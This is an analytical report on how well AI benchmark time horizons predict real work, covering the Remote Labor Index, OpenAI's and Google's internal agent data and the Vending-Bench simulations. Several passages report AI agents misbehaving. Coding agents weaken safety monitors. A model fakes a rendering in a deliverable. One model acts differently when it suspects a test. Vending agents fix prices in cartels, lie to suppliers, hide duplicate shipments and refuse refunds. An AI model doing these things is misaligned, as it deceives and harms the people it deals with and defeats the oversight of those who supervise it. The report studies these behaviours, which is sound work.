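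By July 2026 the best score had risen to about 16%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, while the table in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. At 15.8%, Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, compared with six for the best agent nine months earlier. These scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The original tests gave agents $30 to spend per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises the work and sends it back for revision until it accepts the result or the money runs out. No person steps in, so the set-up is compatible with unsupervised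 operation, but these changes make it hard to isolate the trend in the models themselves.

### How far the software horizon overpredicts

The table below shows predicted scores for three of the models that have both a software horizon and a score on the index. Each prediction comes from applying METR's typical slope to the model's horizon and averaging over the index's distribution of project lengths, which is close to log-normal.

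| Model | Software horizon | Predicted share of projects completed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 37% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 51% | 4.2% |

The software horizon predicts 10 to 15 times too many successes. It also predicts improvement poorly. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5 but completed only one more project. METR's chart has no horizon for Fable 5, but if it was at least as long as Opus 4.6's, the predicted success rate would be at least 51%, while the actual rate was 15.8%.

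A lower horizon for freelance work wouldn't fix this. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, and concluded that time horizons don't fit the index. For example, a professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that no model can, while models finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

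Length may still matter within each kind of work. The long projects may include more of the work that models are good at, in which case a longer video could still be harder than a shorter one. The best model had only 38 successes and the others had far fewer, too few to show much about the effect of length within each kind. But for an owner with a mixture of jobs to hand out, the type of job is clearly a better guide than its length.

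Forcing METR's curve onto these scores produces horizon ratios that mean little. GPT-5 would have a horizon of about three minutes on freelance projects, for a horizon ratio of nearly 50. On the worker-rated tasks, the best models of the same month would have a horizon of 1,300 hours, for a ratio of about 1/570 if one uses GPT-5's software horizon. A forecaster could therefore place work outside software almost six doublings behind software or nine doublings ahead of it, depending on which collection of tasks they used.

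Success rates are a safer basis for a forecast, although they don't yet give a firm date. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best agent's odds of completing a project on the index rose about sevenfold. Two more such increases at the same pace would bring the success rate to 58% in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028. This projection relies on only two points, and the set-up changed between them, so it mainly shows that a score of 16% is not evidence of slow progress. The survey's log-odds rose only about a sixth as fast, but its newest models date from August 2025.

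### Commissions and the work of an owner

Every item in both collections begins after someone has decided what needs doing. One client on the index wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied the voiceover. The company had already chosen to advertise and would learn only later whether the advertisement brought in customers. A business owner has to make that choice and loses money if it was wrong.

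The index leaves out such consequences by design. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each assignment in the survey included all the necessary information. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole professions.

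Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's regular work, where the agents must find some of the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available points. Work that earns partial credit is more useful in an office, where a colleague can finish it, than in a business the agent runs alone.

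Unlike a model taking a test, a business owner can turn work down. If Fable 5 accepted every project and spent its full budget of $150 on each attempt, each acceptable product would cost about $950, well above the average human price of $633. But an agent that took only the kinds of project it could do might run a profitable business even with an overall success rate of 16%.

To do so, it would have to identify which of its products were good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and adjusted it until it accepted the same overall share of older models' work as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the photorealistic picture that was supposed to show it. If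 a business delivered everything this judge approved, clients would reject at least 65% of it.

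## Agents' record on real work inside OpenAI and Google

The freelance projects differ from METR's tasks in both setting and kind of work, so low scores on them don't show whether software horizons apply to real software work. Research inside AI companies is a better test. It is mostly programming and machine-learning experiments, the fields from which METR drew its tasks, but the requests come from staff who need the results. Software horizons should therefore apply to this work if they apply to any work outside a task suite.

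### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) examined the outcomes of tasks that the company's researchers delegated to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have taken, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

Leaving these out could bias the success rate in either direction. A program that crashes has clearly failed and code that a team adopts has clearly succeeded, but an analysis with a subtle mistake may be hard to classify.

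The September figures include tasks in which a researcher intervened. Over the previous six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention, which is a closer measure of unsupervised operation.

The unassisted rate may understate what agents can do alone. A researcher might interrupt an agent because it is failing, but also because they have a better idea or are tired of waiting. Some of the interrupted agents would have succeeded if the researcher had not stepped in.

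### What the agents completed

In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unassisted, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The last column below shows the success rates we would expect from METR's typical slope for a model with the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

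| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Predicted from a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 87% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 79% |

A modest difference between models can't explain the shortfall. OpenAI's October agents may have been weaker than the best public models of November, but even a ten-hour horizon would predict about 75% and 62%.

Success rates varied more with the kind of work than with seven months of progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts agents' unassisted success rate from August to mid-October at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average over all tasks therefore depends heavily on which jobs researchers give to agents.

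Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, describes the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because that 75% includes tasks that agents finished with a researcher's help. If half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October, agents and researchers together completed about 70% of all tasks of that length, twice the unassisted rate.

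Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of that name, is less encouraging about the company's own research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Google's agents could still be capable of long tasks, because a project may barely speed up if agents halve the time spent writing code but experiments still wait for computing power. OpenAI likewise expects its research to speed up less than its figures for code and experiments suggest.

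### Naam's comparison at 80% success

Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can do at work. At 80% success, the horizons he infers from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Each ratio compares a company's internal record with the benchmark horizon of the model it was using.

Naam also infers a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the model-matched ratios use the same internal figures, the two companies' own models had benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore partly reflect differences between companies' models, since the best model's horizon was about four times as long as those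 of OpenAI's and Google's own models.

The two success rates that OpenAI published for October lead to a similar internal figure. Fitting METR's curve to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, gives the slope

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.46/0.54) - \ln(0.35/0.65)}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66$$

The fitted curve crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's 12 minutes. But 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either band, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation. It may be quite wrong if short requests at OpenAI are unlike long ones.

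The gap is also smaller at the 50% horizon, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's data. Success depends less on task length at OpenAI than on METR's suite, so tasks there must be shortened proportionally more to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

### The benchmark side of the ratio

METR hasn't measured a horizon for every model in Naam's comparison. Naam fills the gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for each model across many benchmarks. This kind of conversion uses models that have both a score and a measured horizon to estimate horizons for models that have only a score. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the score can produce a large error in the estimated horizon. The conversion also assumes that the same rise in score always brings the same gain on METR's tasks, which may not be true of a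 model that has improved mainly at mathematics.

Naam's 26.7-hour horizon is for 80% success, whereas METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50%. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so Naam's figure would correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. The conversion may give too high a figure, or it may follow METR's older and easier suite, on which Cotra had guessed that the 50% horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

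METR's November measurement provides a check that doesn't depend on the index. A 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 6.8 hours, which is 23 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Doubts about the index therefore barely affect Naam's ratio of 33, but they do weaken the ratio of 133. The ratio of 111 that Naam calculates for OpenAI from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, is also weaker because it tests a forecast rather than a measured horizon.

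Even if METR's horizons were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered possible, a ratio of about 14 would remain.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March figures shows how much this depends on the choice of 80%:

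| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold in this time. The internal horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slower than METR's trend but not dramatically, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed.

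The 80% result is very sensitive to small changes in the data, though. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double the March figure. The lower success rate on long tasks would have made the fitted curve steeper, which would have made the agents look more reliable on short tasks. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of ten or twenty minutes would be far better evidence than any curve fitted to longer tasks.

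### Harder requests and impossible ones

METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this shift, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that researchers delegate 100 three-hour tasks in March and another 100 in October, and that agents get much better at both routine and difficult ones:

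| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 80, of which 50% succeed | 40, of which 70% succeed |
| Difficult tasks | 20, of which 10% succeed | 60, of which 25% succeed |
| All tasks | 42% succeed | 43% succeed |

The overall rate rises by one point, so an analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the agents had stopped improving. With March's mixture of tasks, the rate would have risen to 61%, which corresponds to a horizon 2.4 times as long on METR's typical slope.

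Conversely, if researchers learnt what agents are bad at and delegated only routine tasks, the rate would rise from 42% to 50% without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of OpenAI's gain. Both effects are probably at work, and the published figures can't separate them. OpenAI could do so by giving its newest agents a sample of the requests from March.

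Some requests are also impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in a system the agent can't reach, or for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow. METR can remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records contain whatever people asked for. Impossible requests limit the success rate of even a perfect agent, so they affect an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. Applied to OpenAI's October figures, the correction looks like this:

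| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost five times as long, which would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 7-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. An agent that recognised an impossible request and explained why it couldn't be done would have done something useful, though the attempt might count as a failure.

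In a reply to critics, Naam discusses the problem of impossible tasks, the choice of index, and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. The critics are right that each makes the exact ratio uncertain, but none seems large enough to close the gap on its own.

### Could Anthropic be far ahead?

Naam's model-matched ratios compare OpenAI's and Google's records with those companies' own models, which answers part of the objection about Anthropic. A lead by Anthropic would explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison switches to the best model anywhere, but it wouldn't explain the initial 33. To have an internal horizon 33 times OpenAI's, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, or about 18 months at the pace of METR's November trend.

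Anthropic does seem to be getting a lot out of its agents. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Based on METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra didn't work on METR's report or see the unredacted version.

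These findings concern the speed of research, which agents can greatly increase even when they need frequent help. Calculating a ratio for Anthropic would require its unassisted success rates by task length. Naam fairly criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Whose hours?

Different definitions of human time might explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR measures how long a task would take a person with little prior context, whereas OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long it would take one of its own researchers. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the difference here were as large, the ratio of 33 at 80% success would fall to between about 2 and 7, and the ratio of 12 at 50% success might disappear.

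The factor comes from only a few repairs at another organisation, and OpenAI hasn't made clear which kind of person its estimates assume. Timing outside engineers on a sample of the delegated tasks would show whether METR's horizons and OpenAI's record really disagree.

The internal figure would matter to a business owner even if the two figures agreed, because owners know their own businesses and measure work by how long it takes them. An owner who hears that agents can do 27-hour tasks may imagine handing over three days of work, when the equivalent at OpenAI might take an experienced researcher two hours.

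### What this implies for a business

People at OpenAI still make many of the kinds of decisions that running a business requires. They set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, it found that very little of it was high-level planning. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

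Even when an agent does nearly all the work, an expert often makes the final decision. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude found and fixed the fault in a data pipeline, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may need only a minute to answer, but if the engineer sometimes says no, the system isn't running unsupervised, and its good record depends partly on those refusals.

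The company data therefore can't show how well an agent would do if it had to choose its own tasks and deal with the consequences. Most decisions in a shop are easier than writing code for a leading AI company, so 46% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would get a bread order or a staff rota right. The data are more useful for estimating how much a forecaster should correct for the difference between test tasks and real work. Moving from a task suite to real work in the same field may cut an agent's horizon by a factor of ten or more at the same success rate, and a shop is also in a different field from METR's suite.

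Agents did best at monitoring training runs, which resembles part of a shopkeeper's day because both involve watching for something to go wrong. An agent that got a daily check right 79% of the time, with independent errors, would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a 21-day working month without a mistake. Most problems it missed in a shop would still be there the next morning, when it could catch them. But an agent can also interfere with the checks themselves. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI had staff who could investigate and restore the safeguards, but a shop run entirely by an agent might have nobody who knew they had changed.

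## Vending-Bench, a simulated year of running a business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built Vending-Bench to find out whether models can keep doing a simple job for a long time. An agent gets $500, a vending machine and an instruction to make money, and it has to work out the rest. Unlike METR's task suites, Vending-Bench follows one agent through one business for months of simulated time, and nobody corrects the agent.

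### How the simulated business works

In the first version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the vending machine has 12 slots and costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If an address belongs to a real company, the language model GPT-4o writes a reply overnight, using facts about that company. To place an order, the agent emails the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. It receives an email when the goods reach its storage room a few days later.

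A second AI agent stands in for a human worker. It follows the first agent's instructions to fill the machine, collect cash and change prices. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. The first agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought.

A program calculates the sales. GPT-4o gives each product a reference price, a normal number of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at a reference price of $2, and each 1% added to that price reduces sales by 1.5%. The daily profit is $10.00 at $2.00, $10.20 at $2.20 and $9.80 at $2.40. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. The agent doesn't see any of these settings, so finding the best price takes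 many days of sales records, although no single decision is hard.

A run of the first version lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its purchase price.

### High averages and collapsed runs in 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who knew nothing about the task in advance played for five hours.

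| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Person (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth overstates how well it ran the business. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and ended only one with more than its original $500 in cash. In its most successful run, it kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage. The score included this growing stock at full cost, whether or not anyone would have bought it.

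Most collapses began when the agent assumed that an order had already arrived on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although it might come later that day. The worker agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI, and it answered later prompts by insisting that the business was dead. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its commands in ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that it had failed, but hundreds of messages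 later it noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

In all these cases, the agent could have recovered from the original error, but its response made the error fatal or nearly fatal. Much the same happened in the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

Backlund and Petersson concluded that the agents' growing history can't be the sole cause of the collapses. The agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of that history, roughly 20,000 words, and had to save anything older in notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after this memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

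The correlation between when a model stops selling and when its memory fills is poor evidence that full memory doesn't cause collapses, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111, and without it the correlation rises to 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that full memory causes collapses, since a model that writes little per simulated day will tend to reach both dates later. An experiment with GPT-4o mini gives better evidence, because the model did worse with more memory when it was given 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. A model can also misread a delivery date without having a memory problem.

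### A full year and less honest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and draws on the company's experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. It is told that nobody will help it and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock no longer raises the score.

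A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs averages the balance over five runs. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Gemini 3 Pro held the record until Opus 4.6 beat it. The record has since almost doubled:

| Record holder | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | $10,937 |
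| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages over six runs per model of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than Opus 5 had. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, ranked 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. On the September list, 12th place would mean a balance of about $7,500 to $8,000, roughly what Opus 4.6 had earned nine months before.

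All of these sums are far below what the business could probably make. Andon Labs estimates, according to Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, which takes about $170 a day. GPT-6 Astra made $41 a day. An ordinary beginner would probably also fall far short of the estimate. The person who tried the easier first version gained about $5 a day.

The balances also leave out the cost of running the agent, which is $810 in fees per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees and the starting $500 leaves a profit of about $14,200 for Astra and about $13,800 for Sol.

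### How much human time a simulated year contains

Simulated time can't be equated with the task length that a horizon measures. The best model in the March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues had a horizon of 56 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was older than that model. If a simulated day counts as eight hours of work, Sonnet's average of 102 days comes to 816 hours. Under the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have less than one chance in 10<sup>245</sup> of lasting that long.

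The human participant played 67 simulated days in five hours, or about four and a half minutes per day. Each day goes quickly because the simulation skips the waiting and the worker agent does the physical work. At that pace, a human would take 7.6 hours to play Sonnet's 102 days.

That removes most, but not all, of the contradiction. With a constant hazard and a one-hour horizon, the average time to failure is 1.44 hours, or 19 simulated days, less than a fifth of how long Sonnet lasted. The gap is larger for GPT-4o, whose horizon of under ten minutes implies about three days, but whose sales continued for 65. The conversion is unreliable because it uses one person's pace, but even if a typical person were twice as fast, GPT-4o would have lasted about ten times longer than expected.

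This is partly because a stocked machine keeps selling for a while after the agent has stopped doing anything useful. Shop decisions may also be easier for a model than METR's software tasks of the same length. But the main reason is probably that most errors in a shop don't end the business. If Sonnet made errors at the rate a one-hour horizon implies, about one every 87 minutes of human time, its record would mean that only one in five errors was fatal. For GPT-4o, the share would be about one in 20.

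The early failures are also evidence on whether the hazard falls within a task. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, while the fifth earned a high score. Three of GPT-4o mini's runs failed early and two did well. In METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall. That explanation mostly doesn't apply here, because every run of a model begins with the same business. A more natural explanation is that agents were especially likely to fail at the first delivery, and those that understood it were less likely to fail afterwards. But five runs per model are very few, and even the successful agents used their tools less after about 120 days.

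At the participant's pace, a full simulated year would take a person about 27 hours, which coincidentally equals the best horizon METR reported in November 2026. The second version may take a person longer because of the bargaining, but it doesn't seem to require more steps. It takes 8 to 16 messages per simulated day, and o3-mini's longest run of the first version used about nine a day.

Models could get through that year well before their horizons reached 27 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which under a constant hazard gives it a 21% chance of completing 27 hours of work and a 0.04% chance of doing so in five runs out of five. Yet none of its five runs ended in bankruptcy. Andon Labs reports its balance as $8,018 ± $1,367, and one bankruptcy, with a balance near zero, would have made the spread larger than that, whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error.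 The same calculation rules out a bankruptcy in any of the 50 runs by the ten best models on the September leaderboard.

Opus 4.6's time horizon implies it would have made about eight errors in those five simulated years, and none of them ended the business.

Survival is a low standard, however. A time horizon requires a pass mark, and Vending-Bench has none. The best models succeed nearly every time if success means finishing with more than the original $500, but always fail if it means coming close to $63,000. Researchers can't calculate a time horizon from the simulation until someone decides how much money a competent manager should make.

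### Steady dollars and exponential horizons

Andon Labs also plots balances against release dates. A straight line through the record-setting Western models rises by $822 a month, and one through the Chinese models rises by $1,047. METR's time horizons double every few months. If both charts measure progress at long tasks, it seems odd that balances grow linearly while time horizons grow exponentially.

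Andon Labs reports that a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation in the Western models' balances (an R² of 0.95). This doesn't establish that the growth is linear, because balances that grew exponentially from $5,478 to $15,515 would fit a straight line even better, with an R² of about 0.98. The monthly gains are better evidence. The record rose by about $1,000 a month between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, and at about the same rate from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra. If it had kept growing at its initial percentage rate, it would have passed $20,000 by September. This favours a straight line, though it relies on three averages that are each uncertain by $1,000 or more.

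A ceiling of $63,000 explains only part of this slowdown. Growth toward a ceiling typically follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly exponential at first. On such a curve, the monthly percentage growth would have fallen by about a sixth between Gemini 3 Pro's balance and Astra's, but it fell by about 40%.

The choice of scale matters more. Nguyen and Fithian found a steady rise in ability, which appears on METR's curve as exponential growth in the horizon. If profit rises in proportion to ability, both charts can be right, because profit would rise steadily while the horizon grows exponentially. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each doubling of the horizon would then correspond to roughly $3,000 more at the end of the simulated year.

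Such a relationship is plausible for a single vending machine. If it sells 30 items a day, negotiating 15 cents off the average purchase price adds about $1,600 a year, and another 15 cents adds the same amount again. Each improvement adds to the profit rather than multiplying it, and the agent can't compound its gains by opening a second machine. An owner who could reinvest the money might grow the business much faster with the same skill.

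The balance also measures something different now. In 2025 it depended largely on whether an agent kept working at all. Andon Labs observes that today's best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap products, by bargaining or by changing suppliers. A time horizon measures something closer to staying on task than to bargaining, so once agents keep working through nearly every run, a longer horizon may bring in little extra money.

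Steady growth in dollars therefore counts against extending the software trend to profits, though it is no evidence that the trend itself is wrong. If the record balance grew by $822 a month, it would reach $63,000 in mid-2031. If it doubled as fast as task horizons, it would get there in the spring of 2027. For a single machine, the results so far favor the slower path, although a model that found a much better strategy could rise above it at any time.

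### Rankings and the spread between runs

METR's chart lacks most of the top ten models on Vending-Bench, so their scores can't be compared with their time horizons model by model. Other tests of ability rank the models very differently. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's own office work, yet Fable 5.1 earned about a third as much as Astra in the simulation. Fable 5.2 is one of the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index but came 12th on Vending-Bench.

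The gap between $5,422 and $15,515 is too large to be noise. Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, since Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245 and both have uncertainties of more than $1,000.

Fable 5.2's low rank may reflect its approach to the job more than its ability. 新智元 reports that the model suspected it was being tested and recalled from the original paper how the simulation sets prices. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a simulation with several vending sites, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. For example, a low bank balance doesn't show whether an agent was unable to bargain or didn't take the suppliers seriously.

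Both problems cost an owner the same, but they affect a forecast differently. A more capable model won't necessarily be less suspicious, and a model that is suspicious in a simulation may behave normally in a real shop.

Results now vary much less between runs. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than four times its worst result. For the ten leading models of September 2026, the reported uncertainty ranges from 5% to 19% of the balance, and Astra's is 7%.

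This is the most encouraging result for unsupervised operation, but it doesn't establish the reliability that a cautious owner would want. Five survivals in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Pooling the 50 runs of the top ten models lowers that limit to about 6%, if we generously assume the models are equally reliable. METR gives an example of work worth automating only at 98% reliability, which would require a failure rate of 2% or less. The runs also cover only one kind of business in one city.

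### Competing machines, cartels and lies

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a year. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because each used a human name. Competition usually lowers earnings. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, 27% less than when it ran alone. Grok 4.7's average fell by 25% to $7,930, and Opus 5.5's fell by 12% to $8,094.

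Some agents tried to avoid price wars by fixing prices, which is illegal in most real markets. Claude World describes how Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models but earned less.

Fable 5 then went back toward the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it started every cartel in five Arena games, and that it called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then proposed it later in the same game. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished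 behind both of its rivals in the Arena.

The agents also didn't always keep to the prices they had suggested. In the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

Agents also lie when they run a machine alone. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas, because it was paying $1.35. The supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 recorded a policy in its notes of concealing duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

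Such lies raise the balance, so the score partly measures how willing a model is to cheat in a simulation without courts. A real supplier might check the claim, cancel the contract or sue. A real cartel could bring a fine large enough to close a small business, but the simulation just records the cartel's profits as income. Cheating isn't necessary for a high score, however, since GPT-6 Astra achieved one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

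Good behaviour doesn't carry over reliably from one model to the next, either. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The GPT models got worse. Switching from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would save an owner about $700 a year in fees, but GPT-6 Sol lies to suppliers and keeps goods it never paid for.

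## AI-run shops and cafés, and the demands that task suites leave out

Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, so they can't haggle, forge a letter or steal a drink. Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café, where people can do all of these things. These businesses are too few and too unusual to yield a time horizon, but their failures are useful to forecasters because many involve demands that METR's tasks leave out.

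### What the agents decided and what people did

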